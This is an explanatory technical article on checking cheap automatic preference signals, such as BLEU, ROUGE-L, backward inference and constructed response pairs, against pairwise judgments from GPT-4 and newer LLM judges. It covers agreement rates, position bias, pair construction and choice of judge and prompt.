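# Validating a cheap automatic preference signal against GPT-4 pairwise judgments

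## What it means to validate a cheap preference signal

Developers of large language models often need to know which of two responses to an instruction is better, both to train models and to rank finished ones by how often their responses win. People can make these comparisons, and so can a strong language model, but both cost too much to use on every pair. Developers therefore also use cheap automatic preference signals, which are scores or rules that pick the better response without asking a person or a strong model. Examples include the score from a small network and a rule as crude as "take the longer response".

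Validating an automatic preference signal means checking, on a sample of response pairs, how often it picks the same response as an evaluator that people already trust. GPT-4 became the standard choice for this evaluator in 2023, and its successors now fill that role.

### One instruction, two responses

Suppose a user writes, "Explain to a ten-year-old, in two sentences, why the sky is blue." Response A reads, "Sunlight is a mix of colours, and air bounces the blue part around more than the rest. So blue light reaches your eyes from every part of the sky." Response B is correct, but it is six sentences long and mentions wavelengths and "Rayleigh scattering".

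The signal in this example is a small network that reads an instruction and a response and outputs a score. It gives A 0.4 and B 1.1, so it picks B. The judge is a strong language model that receives the instruction and both responses in a single prompt and compares them. It picks A, because B ignores the two-sentence limit and would confuse most ten-year-olds. If the signal and the judge pick the same response on 150 of 200 pairs, an evaluator reports an agreement rate of 75%.

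A pairwise judgment is the judge's verdict on two responses shown together, and it can be first, second or tie. A tie means the judge rated neither response better. The agreement rate is the share of counted pairs on which the signal and the judge pick the same response. Evaluators differ over whether to count pairs with a tie.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) put the two responses in random order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred the second response 61% of the time, while people judging the same pairs chose each position almost exactly half the time.

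A seed is a number that fixes one source of randomness, so anyone who uses the same seed gets the same draw. One seed may determine which pairs are sampled, and another may determine which response comes first. Changing a seed changes the agreement rate somewhat, even when the signal and the judge stay the same.

### Why anyone wants a cheaper signal

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and proposed strong language models as a substitute. Pairwise judging with these models also gets expensive, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared. Their test set, MT-Bench, has 80 questions with two turns each. Six models form 15 pairings, which makes 2,400 comparisons, or 4,800 judge calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Twelve models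 form 66 pairings and need 21,120 calls in both orders.

Training needs far more judgments. One of the public datasets used in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in a pair of responses and a human label. Relabelling it with a judge, with each pair shown in both orders, would take 340,000 calls. A developer who samples fresh responses at every round of training would pay for new judgments each time, and that expense becomes hard to justify at a million pairs per round.

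Cost still affects which current models researchers use as judges. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) left GPT-5.1 out of the judging panel for some of its comparisons because of the expense. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, found that two judges agreed with experts almost equally well and chose the smaller one, o4-mini, because its calls cost less.

Validation helps decide whether the signal can label the remaining pairs alone or whether some or all of them should still go to the judge. For example, in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) used data from customer calls to test "decision models", which return one option from a fixed list and a probability instead of writing text. Several did about as well as many ordinary language models at sorting calls into categories. The decision models did worse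 at comparing two AI-written summaries. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, the best one reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3.8 Flash, an inexpensive ordinary language model, reached 0.64, and two smaller decision models scored around zero. Gemini-Decision-1 ranked third of 22 models at classification but tenth at judging, so its classification rank would not have predicted its judging rank well. Given these results, a company could use a decision model for classification and a stronger model for pairwise comparisons.

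### A stand-in for a stand-in

Most developers ultimately care whether people prefer a response. They use GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for human preferences, and the automatic signal as a proxy for GPT-4's judgments. Validating the signal against GPT-4 tests only the second proxy. Evidence that GPT-4 agrees with people has to come from elsewhere, usually published studies.

A signal can agree with the GPT-4 judge on most pairs, and the judge with people on most pairs, while the signal agrees with people much less often. Suppose the signal matches the judge on 80% of pairs and the judge matches people on 85%, with no ties. Because each pair has only two responses, the signal matches people when it agrees with the judge and the judge agrees with people, and also when both disagree. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, the signal matches people on 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71%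 of pairs. If they never occur on the same pair, the figure drops to 65%, and if they overlap as much as possible, it rises to 95%. A signal that shares the judge's biases is at the low end of that range, because it matches the judge on the pairs where the judge disagrees with people.

### How GPT-4 became the yardstick

The figure that did most to establish GPT-4 in this role came from MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues collected answers to the 80 questions from six models, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a small model with no training as an assistant. They recruited 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, whom they classed as experts. Each labeller compared answers on at least 20 questions, which produced about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, and an answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times.

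On the first turn of the conversations, GPT-4 and the experts picked the same response 85% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties; with ties included, they fall to 66% and 63%. The human figure also rests on fewer pairs than the dataset's size suggests, since Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that only 761 of the 2,400 comparisons in the released data had votes from two or more people.

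GPT-4's 85% agreement with experts, compared with 81% between experts, does not prove that it judged better than they did. Suppose each expert picks the more popular response with the same probability *p* on every pair, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.81 when *p* is about 0.89. A judge that always picked the popular response would therefore agree with a single expert 89% of the time. Under this simple model, GPT-4's agreement rate falls between that of another expert and that of a judge that always picks the popular response, which is a respectable result for an automatic judge.

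Zheng and colleagues also showed labellers GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of those cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This is weaker evidence than the agreement rate, because a fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong.

Rafailov and colleagues ran a separate check in the same year, in their work on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They used GPT-4 to decide which summaries of Reddit posts were better, then asked people to judge some of the same comparisons. They compared three sets of summaries with the same baseline, which was a set of summaries from a model trained with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, and sampled at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. They also tried two prompts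 for GPT-4. The simple prompt asked which summary better captured the important information. The concise prompt also asked which was more concise, because GPT-4 had preferred long, repetitive summaries more than people did.

| | DPO | Fine-tuning only | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate according to people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate according to GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
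| Win rate according to GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4 agrees with a person, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4 agrees with a person, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Two people agree | 65% | not measured | 87% |

Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, and the two columns with a human baseline support this. But one column is much weaker evidence than the other. People rejected the temperature-1 summaries 83% of the time, so a rule that always chose the opponent would have agreed with them about 83% of the time without any judgment. The DPO column is the harder test, and there both GPT-4 and the second human reached only 65% to 70% agreement.

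With the simple prompt, GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly more often than with the concise prompt, but it preferred PPO to DPO overall, while people preferred DPO. A judge can therefore agree with people more often on single pairs and still pick a different overall winner. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to the human ones.

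Recent papers still use GPT-4 and its variants as judges, and still cite the 2023 figures. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored their models with GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, and found that GPT-4o-mini matched a human annotator on 442 of 500 pairs. That agreement is high, but it reflects one person's taste. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support responses, uses MT-Bench's 63% and 81% as its human reference point. Those figures come from graduate students comparing chatbot answers on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and may be a poor guide to how often people agree on what is comforting.

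### How far newer judges agree with people

The models used as judges have improved greatly since 2023, but their agreement with people has not risen towards 100%. Wedgwood and colleagues compared three judges with human choices on 27,734 pairs from general conversation. GPT-5.1 matched people on 70.0% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 68.0% and Gemini 3 Flash on 70.5%. If a signal matches a judge on 80% of pairs and the judge matches people on 70%, the signal would match people on 62%, assuming the failures are independent. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found similar agreement on 500 pairs of data-analysis reports, voted on by users who had brought their own data and questions. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro each matched the users' votes on between 66% and 67% of pairs.

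These numbers do not show that judges have got worse since GPT-4's 85%, because the tests differed. Wedgwood and colleagues removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, leaving matters of taste, and made the judges choose a winner every time. MT-Bench's 85% excludes pairs for which GPT-4 did not pick a clear winner, and many of its pairs compare a strong model with a weak one, which makes agreement easier. Neither of the 2026 studies reports how often humans agreed with each other on its pairs, so it is hard to say how much higher a judge could have scored.

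Where researchers measured how often people agree with each other, the rate was often low. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares research ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave exactly the same verdict as a person on 64% and 65% of comparisons, while two people did so on 44%. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports 68% agreement between judge and expert and 58% between experts, but it used only ten pairs with five experts each, so the margin of error is wide (54% to 80% for the judge). The majority arithmetic applies here too, because a judge that tracks the common view will agree with individuals more often than a typical pair of individuals, who each stray from that view, will agree with each other. On scoring tasks the two figures tend to be closer. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's ratings of research ideas correlate with experts' ratings at 0.59, and the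 experts' ratings correlate with each other at 0.57.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) showed that such comparisons can overstate how well a judge does relative to people. Researchers often score the judge against the median of a human panel, which smooths out individual noise, but score people against each other, noise included. In one case, nine students rated the readability of Java code. The judge, Mistral Large, agreed with the panel's median at 0.28 on a chance-corrected scale, while the students agreed with each other at only 0.23. When He and colleagues scored each student against the median of the other eight, the human figure rose to 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached 0.17 to 0.19 on the same code, and also fell short of the matched human baseline overall on the other two benchmarks. The study covered ratings of software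 rather than pairs of chatbot responses, but the same mismatch can arise wherever a judge is scored against a pooled human label.

On some subjects, a judge's choices can also fail to track people's preferences at all. In Wedgwood and colleagues' data, GPT-5.1 agreed with users' preferences only about 30% of the time on Reddit questions about academia and law, well below the 50% expected by chance. Users there preferred short, informal answers and pointers to outside resources, which GPT-5.1 did not favor.

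When a judge disagrees with people, the judge is not always wrong. Sun and colleagues picked out 37 comparisons in which one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, while people chose it in 41%. The judges themselves had decided which report was more correct, so the test is biased in their favor, but it still illustrates that human preference and quality are different targets. A validation should specify which of the two the signal is meant to track.

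### The order of the work

An evaluator starts by choosing the signal and building pairs of responses for it to compare. The evaluator then runs the judge on each pair in both orders to expose position bias, decides how to count ties, and compares the agreement rate with those of chance and very simple rules. Repeating the run with other seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. If the pairs come from perturbations (deliberate changes to an instruction, a response or a model that produce a worse or different response), the evaluator also recomputes agreement on subsets restricted to progressively larger changes. These steps should come before any conclusion about what the agreement rate implies about people or which uses of the signal it can support.

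## Choosing the signal and building the response pairs

Most automatic preference signals score each response separately and then compare the scores. Let *s*(*x*, *y*) be the score for response *y* to instruction *x*. The response with the higher score wins, and equal scores count as a tie. The difference between the scores is the score margin.

The small network in the sky example is a reward model, which learns to score responses from many labelled preferences. The signals below don't need these labels. They come from comparing each response with a reference answer, predicting the instruction from the response, or deliberately making one response worse.

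### Comparing a response with a reference answer

A reference answer is a response that the evaluator already trusts, written by a person or a strong model. The simplest way to use one is to count shared words. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, starts with the share of the response's word sequences that also occur in the reference. Call this share *p*₁ for single words, *p*₂ for two-word sequences, and so on up to *p*₄. Then

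BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty, which stops very short responses from scoring well. It equals 1 if the response is longer than the reference, and exp(1 − reference length ÷ response length) otherwise. With several references, a sequence counts if it occurs in any of them.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words, precision *P* is *L* divided by the length of the response, recall *R* is *L* divided by the length of the reference, and

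ROUGE-L = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose an instruction asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue, and the reference is "Air scatters blue light more than red light." Response A is "Air scatters blue light most." Response B is "Air scatters red light more than blue light," which is backwards. To keep the arithmetic short, the table uses a version of BLEU that counts only single words and two-word sequences.

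| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 4 of 5 | 8 of 8 |
| Two-word sequences found in the reference | 3 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Brevity penalty | exp(1 − 8/5) = 0.55 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.55 × √(0.80 × 0.75) = 0.43 | 1 × √(1 × 0.71) = 0.85 |
| Longest common subsequence | 4 words | 6 words |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Both measures pick B, the wrong answer, because swapping "red" and "blue" changes the meaning but leaves most of the word sequences intact.

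Embedding similarity tries to compare meanings instead of words. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If *e*(*y*) is the vector for the response and *e*(*z*) the vector for the reference, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

*s*(*x*, *y*) = *e*(*y*) · *e*(*z*) / (‖*e*(*y*)‖ ‖*e*(*z*)‖)

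BERTScore is a finer-grained variant that computes a vector for each word or word fragment, matches the vectors from one text to those from the other, and combines the similarities.

### How well reference-based signals work

BLEU can judge open-ended text surprisingly well when it has good references, despite its poor reputation for the task. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested it on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. They dropped ties and very short or long texts, had several language models write references, and kept 889 instructions. A rule that always picked the longer response agreed with users 65.1% of the time. BLEU with five references reached 74.2%, and two strong reward models reached 76.7% and 77.6% (the introduction gives 75.6% for the second model). With 889 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about three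 points, so BLEU clearly beats the length rule, but its gap to the reward models is uncertain. All of these figures measure agreement with users, not with a GPT-4 judge.

BLEU's agreement with users depended heavily on which model wrote the references. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU agreed with users over 72% of the time. With one from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, agreement fell to 60.9%, below that of the length rule. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, gave only 69.5%, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the responses. Long references contain many word sequences that neither response could match.

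References also add to the cost. A fast implementation of BLEU scores a response in 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 39 for the smaller reward model, but Chang and colleagues paid $237 to have Claude write references for 50,000 instructions. One reference serves any number of responses to the same instruction, so BLEU is better value for a developer who scores dozens of responses per instruction than for one who scores only two.

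In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested signals that use human-written references. They collected 438 instructions of 11 types and built four response pairs for each, or 1,752 pairs. Four people judged every pair. Their agreement rate is the share of cases in which a method matches the most common verdict of three of the four people, averaged over the four ways to choose three. For the human rate, they compared the remaining person with the same three, so it is a fair baseline. The table shows the overall results and those for five of the 11 task types.

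| Agreement with people | ROUGE | Embedding similarity | GPT-4 as judge | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 52.4% | 48.4% | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Questions about a given text | 70.3% | 68.8% | 54.8% | 71.9% |
| Rewriting | 70.4% | 64.8% | 68.6% | 69.9% |
| Classification | 50.0% | 61.9% | 52.1% | 69.8% |
| Fact checking | 70.3% | 71.5% | 56.3% | 71.0% |
| All 11 types | 60.3% | 62.5% | 59.4% | 67.0% |

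Overall, both cheap signals agreed with people slightly more often than GPT-4 did. This may be partly because GPT-4 could declare ties, which people did only 4.9% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people more often than GPT-4, at 64.8%. On pairs like these, a low agreement rate between ROUGE and GPT-4 would be weak evidence against ROUGE.

Lyu and colleagues found that ROUGE and embedding similarity agreed with people more often when the references came from GPT-4 Turbo instead of humans. They attribute this to style, since model responses resemble each other more than they resemble human writing. Judge models given a reference in their prompt, however, did better with human references.

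The averages also hide a large difference between short and long answers. Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, took 15 examples from each of 20 tasks and had three people rate models' answers for correctness on a three-point scale. They then measured pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a metric puts in the same order as people do, including ties. On English tasks with short answers, ROUGE-L scored 0.90, almost as high as GPT-4 with a reference answer in its prompt (0.93). On tasks with long answers, ROUGE-L scored 0.48, BERTScore 0.54 and GPT-4 0.58. A task such as writing a title has many good answers, and a single reference covers few of them.

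Word overlap can also mislead on short answers. In one task, the possible labels included "B entails A" and "B contradicts A". A model that chose the wrong label still got a ROUGE-L score of about 0.66, because two of the three words matched. Overlap between labels may help explain why ROUGE did no better than chance on classification in HREF. An evaluator should therefore look at the actual answers before assuming that word overlap suits a short-answer task.

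### Guessing the instruction from the response

Backward inference needs no reference answer. A small language model sees only the response and guesses the instruction that produced it. The signal then compares this guess with the real instruction, on the theory that a response that does what the user asked will reveal what the user asked. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, call their version FLIP and measure the similarity with a word-level F1 score. If *x* is the real instruction, *x*′ the guess, and *m* the number of words they share, then

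*s*(*x*, *y*) = F1(*x*, *x*′) = 2*m* / (words in *x* + words in *x*′)

Before counting words, FLIP converts the text to lowercase and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". The instruction "Explain to a ten-year-old, in two sentences, why the sky is blue" then has ten words. Suppose the model guesses "Explain to a child why the sky is blue" from the short, simple response. This guess has seven words, six of them shared with the instruction, so the score is 12/17 = 0.71. From the response about wavelengths, the model guesses "Explain Rayleigh scattering and why the sky is blue", which has eight words, five of them shared, so the score is 10/18 = 0.56. The simple response scores higher, which matches the judge's choice.

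Wang and colleagues tested FLIP on 1,313 instructions from RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses, so random choice gives 25% accuracy. They also tried other ways to compare the guessed instruction with the real one, using four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to guess the instruction.

| Similarity measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word-level F1 | 37.4% |
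| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 35.2% |
| BLEU | 34.9% |
| A rating from Qwen3-32B | 31.8% |
| Embedding similarity (RoBERTa) | 27.7% |
| A rating from the model that made the guess | 21.0% |

The measure that needed the least computation did best. One likely reason is that a bad response often answers a related question, and related questions have nearly the same embeddings. Wang and colleagues contrast a request for three causes of the French Revolution with one for a general overview that stresses the causes. The two requests mean similar things but call for different responses.

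Across 13 small models, FLIP's accuracy averaged 34.5%, while asking the same models to judge the responses directly gave 17% to 21%, depending on the method. The direct methods fell below chance partly because the scoring counted ties and badly formatted verdicts as errors. Most of FLIP's success came from the part of the benchmark that tests whether a response stays on topic. FLIP scored 59.6% there, but only 27.9% on factual accuracy, 27.2% on mathematics and 23.3% on precise instructions, the last of which is slightly below chance. With six larger models, direct pairwise comparison beat FLIP on factual accuracy and mathematics.

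Backward inference is unsuitable for some responses. A correct refusal to help with a dangerous request may reveal the request and still score badly, and a one-word answer gives the model almost no information about the instruction. Wang and colleagues left out the parts of the benchmark with such responses. A bad response could also score highly just by repeating the instruction.

### Making one response worse on purpose

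The remaining approach sets the preference before anyone compares the responses. A developer produces one response, *y*⁺, under conditions that should make it good and another, *y*⁻, under conditions that should make it bad. The signal always ranks *y*⁺ higher, with *s*(*x*, *y*⁺) = 1 and *s*(*x*, *y*⁻) = 0. The score margin is therefore the same for every pair and doesn't indicate how clear the difference is.

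Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, use two contrasting prompts. They start with a conversation and create a positive prompt *p*⁺, which asks for a harmless reply, for example, and a negative prompt *p*⁻, which asks for a harmful one. The same model *M* answers both, and the label follows from the prompts:

*y*⁺ = *M*(*p*⁺), *y*⁻ = *M*(*p*⁻), and *y*⁺ counts as better

The two prompts should differ as much as possible in the quality of interest and as little as possible in wording. If the positive prompt were also longer or more formal, the responses might differ in length or tone as well, and a signal could pick the right one based on those differences instead of the quality of interest.

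Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, change the instruction instead. A model first answers the original instruction *x*. It then writes a modified instruction *x*′ that is closely related to *x* but has a different meaning, and answers that as well as it can:

*y*⁺ = *M*(*x*), *y*⁻ = *M*(*x*′), and *y*⁺ counts as the better response to *x*

In the sky example, *x*′ might ask why sunsets are red. A good answer to that question is fluent, accurate and about the right length, but it does not answer the one about the sky. This makes the bad response harder to spot than one that is bad in every way. In a comparison of training data, a judge trained on such pairs scored 83.8 on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark for reward models and judges. A judge trained on pairs whose worse response came from directly asking for a bad answer scored 80.7.

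Both methods assume that the response meant to be worse is worse, and neither requires anyone to check each pair. This assumption fails if a weak model ignores the word "harmful" and answers both prompts alike. It also fails if the modified instruction is so close to the original that a good answer to one is a good answer to the other, as when "ten-year-old" becomes "nine-year-old", or if the model follows the original instruction so poorly that its response is no better than the other.

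Yang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how accurate these labels are. They trained one preference model on their constructed pairs and another on ordinary pairs labelled by a language model, then compared both with 2,000 human labels. With training data from LLaMA-7B, the model trained on constructed pairs agreed with the human labels on 64.4% of helpfulness comparisons, and the other agreed on 60.6%. On harmlessness, the figures were 52.4% and 35.6%, so even the better model barely beat chance. These figures measure the trained models' accuracy, and the labels themselves could be more or less accurate.

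In a more direct test, they kept the constructed pairs but relabelled them with a language model. When LLaMA-7B did the labelling, GPT-4 preferred the assistant trained on the original labels in 86.0% of harmlessness comparisons. With the larger LLaMA-30B, that share fell to 54.6%, and on story outlines GPT-4 preferred the assistant trained on LLaMA-30B's labels 63.6% of the time. Constructed labels therefore seem most useful when the alternative is a weak labeller.

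### Measuring the size of a perturbation

A perturbation can be anything from one changed word to a completely different instruction, so an evaluator needs a way to measure it. Perturbation strength is a number *d*(*u*, *u*′) that describes how far the altered text *u*′ is from the original text *u* on a stated scale, with 0 meaning no change. The perturbation threshold *τ* is the minimum strength a pair must reach to be counted. At threshold *τ*,

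agreement rate = agreeing pairs with *d* ≥ *τ* / all counted pairs with *d* ≥ *τ*

A threshold of 0 includes every pair. Three scales are practical for text.

| Scale | Definition | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Edit share | Fewest words to insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the longer text | 0 to 1 |
| Embedding distance | 1 − cosine of the angle between *e*(*u*) and *e*(*u*′) | 0 to 2, usually below 1 |
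| Altered constraints | Number of requirements in the instruction that the perturbation changes, removes or violates | 0 to the number of requirements |

These scales can rank the same changes differently. The sky instruction has 12 words, counting "ten-year-old" as one. Changing "two sentences" to "six sentences" replaces one word, for an edit share of 1/12, or about 0.08, but alters one constraint. Rewording the instruction as "Tell a ten-year-old in two sentences why the sky looks blue" takes three edits, for an edit share of 0.25, and alters no constraint. A threshold of 0.2 on edit share would keep the rewording and drop the change to the length constraint.

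Unlike edit share, embedding distance stays small under harmless rewording, but it can also stay small when a minor change has large consequences. Wang and colleagues point out in their work on FLIP that "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings, although an answer about one is useless for the other. Counting constraints comes closest to what users care about, but someone has to list the constraints for each instruction, and a missed word limit counts as much as a wrong topic.

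An evaluator must also specify which texts the scale compares. RLCD's two prompts may differ by a single word while the responses have almost nothing in common, so the edit share is tiny for the prompts and large for the responses. The distance between responses is measured on the texts the judge compares, but it can be large even when the responses are equally good. If the perturbation adds noise to a model's weights, the amount of noise can serve as the scale. The evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the judge's verdicts and report how many pairs remain at each threshold. A single cutoff can be misleading because agreement does not always rise with the threshold.

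### Choosing which pairs to test

Natural pairs consist of two ordinary responses to the same instruction, either from two models or sampled twice from one. In constructed pairs, the evaluator deliberately alters a response to control what differs and by how much. Natural pairs better indicate how a signal will perform in practice. A study can use both kinds but should report their results separately, because a signal that detects a missing paragraph may be useless for choosing between two competent drafts.

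Constructed pairs can also favour one kind of signal. If the worse response answers a modified instruction, backward inference will tend to recover the modified instruction and give the response a low score. FLIP would probably do very well on such pairs, but this would be weak evidence that it can catch factual errors.

*Self-Taught Evaluators* samples 15 judgments per pair when preparing its training data and discards the pair if none matches the constructed label. This is sensible for training, but a validation that dropped the pairs on which the judge disagreed would inflate the agreement rate.

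The mix of tasks matters because agreement varies widely from task to task. In a larger sample of 18,219 Chatbot Arena comparisons, Chang and colleagues classed 6,516 as requests for information and only 278 as multilingual. A signal could fail on every multilingual pair and lose at most 1.5 percentage points of overall agreement. An evaluator who cares about a rare task should sample more of it and report its result separately. The same applies to languages, since Doostmohammadi and colleagues found that ROUGE-L's pairwise accuracy was 0.07 lower in Swedish than in English.

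How much the paired responses should differ depends on how the signal will be used. Pairs that match a strong model with a weak one are easy to judge, and they suit the validation of a signal meant to rank very different models. A developer who wants to pick the best of 16 samples from one model needs pairs of samples from that model, which are much harder to tell apart. Length is worth balancing too. For each instruction, Lyu and colleagues compared a fixed baseline response with two longer and two shorter ones. On these pairs, always choosing the longer response agreed with people 43.1% of the time, compared with 65.1% in BLEUBERI's sample. The two studies differ in other ways, but a signal that mostly rewards length would have agreed with people far more often on the BLEUBERI pairs.

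Taking several pairs from one instruction saves money, particularly if each instruction needs a reference, but each extra pair adds less information than a pair from a new instruction. HREF's four pairs per instruction share the instruction, the human reference and the baseline response, so a poor reference or an unusually good baseline response shifts all four results together. For the same number of judge calls, 400 instructions with one pair each will usually give a more precise estimate than 100 instructions with four.

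Finally, an evaluator should set some pairs aside before choosing settings such as the number of references, the prompt for backward inference, the score margin that counts as a tie and the perturbation threshold. Each choice is a chance to pick whatever happens to give the best result. Lyu and colleagues chose the best method for each of their 11 task types and reported that the combination agreed with people 69.4% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the best single method, but they measured both figures on the same pairs they had used to choose. With about 160 pairs per type, chance can easily move an agreement rate by three or four points, so some of that 1.5-point gain may be luck. Doostmohammadi and colleagues likewise used the same data to fit their tie margin and to evaluate the metrics.

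The solution is to make every choice on one set of pairs and compute the final agreement rate once on another. The split should be by instruction, so that pairs with the same instruction or reference all fall in the same set.

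## Asking the judge: model, prompt and response order

The evaluator asks the judge to compare the two responses in each pair. The verdicts depend on which model is the judge, how the prompt is worded, and which response comes first.

### Which model, and which version

An evaluator can test candidate judges on pairs that people have already labelled. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested 38 language models this way on 1,030 pairs from four datasets. In LLMBar-Natural and LLMBar-Adversarial, one response clearly follows the instruction better, but in the adversarial pairs the worse response is superficially appealing. InstruSum contains summaries written to a specific request, and the remaining pairs come from MT-Bench. *REIFE* ran every judge on each pair in both response orders and averaged the accuracy over the two. The table shows seven of the judges.

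| Judge | LLMBar-Natural | LLMBar-Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 97.5% | 84.5% | 79.8% | 81.3% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.0% | 83.1% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 95.5% | 79.3% | 81.5% | 80.4% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 95.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 80.3% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 68.3% | 80.2% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
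| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.5% | 36.4% | 72.8% | 63.5% | 63.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 52.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% |

The choice of judge matters most on hard pairs. GPT-4o mini did as well as GPT-4o on MT-Bench but fell 16 points behind the August version of GPT-4o on the adversarial pairs, where GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance. An evaluator should therefore test candidate judges on pairs about as hard as those in the validation.

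Liu and colleagues also tested two reward models, which averaged 81%, only three points below GPT-4. When a signal is that accurate, its disagreements with the judge are weak evidence that the signal is wrong.

Judges of similar accuracy can reward different things. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of responses with the same content, one in markdown and the other in plain prose. The share of verdicts favoring markdown exceeded the share favoring plain prose by 76 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 10 points for GPT-4o. A signal that rewards bullet points and headings would probably agree more often with Gemini 2.5 Pro than with GPT-4o, even if it were no better at recognizing good answers.

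A name like "GPT-4o" does not fully identify the judge, because it covers more than one version. The two versions in the table came out three months apart and differ by 3.8 points on the adversarial pairs. "GPT-4 Turbo" is ambiguous too. It can mean gpt-4-1106-preview or gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, which *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) ranks as separate models. A validation should report the model's full dated name, the settings and the dates of the calls.

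Outsiders can repeat the work only while OpenAI still offers the dated version of GPT-4 that it used, so an evaluator who wants to build on a result from 2023 should first check OpenAI's list of retired models. If the version is gone, a newer judge can compare the same pairs, but the new agreement rate will reflect the change of judge as well as any change in the signal. If the original study released its verdicts, the evaluator can separate the two effects by checking how often the new judge agrees with the old one.

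Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy. Llama 3.1 405B did about as well as GPT-4 in the table. Liu and colleagues used open models for most of their other experiments so that others could reproduce them.

### What the prompt asks

The prompt should tell the judge to compare responses on the quality the signal is supposed to track. In the sky example, a judge comparing instruction following should pick A, but one comparing informativeness might pick B. If the signal rewards informativeness and the prompt specifies instruction following, low agreement may only show that the two measure different things.

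Liu and colleagues compared 15 prompting protocols across 25 open-weight models. The base protocol asks the judge to name the better response directly. Others ask it to explain its reasoning first, write its own reference answer, list criteria, or play several evaluators who debate. Seven protocols beat the base protocol by small but statistically significant margins. The best, in which the judge analyses each response separately before comparing them, averaged 67.9% accuracy, against 66.2% for the base protocol. Asking for an explanation first lowered the average slightly, to 65.6%, and the debates lowered it to about 62%.

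The choice of model mattered much more. With the base protocol, the 25 models ranged from 49.6% to 84.5%. Their ranking under this protocol was almost the same as their ranking by average score across all 15 protocols (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order). An evaluator can therefore compare candidate judges with a single prompt and refine the prompt afterwards. The prompt should be refined with the chosen judge, because weak and strong models benefited most from different protocols.

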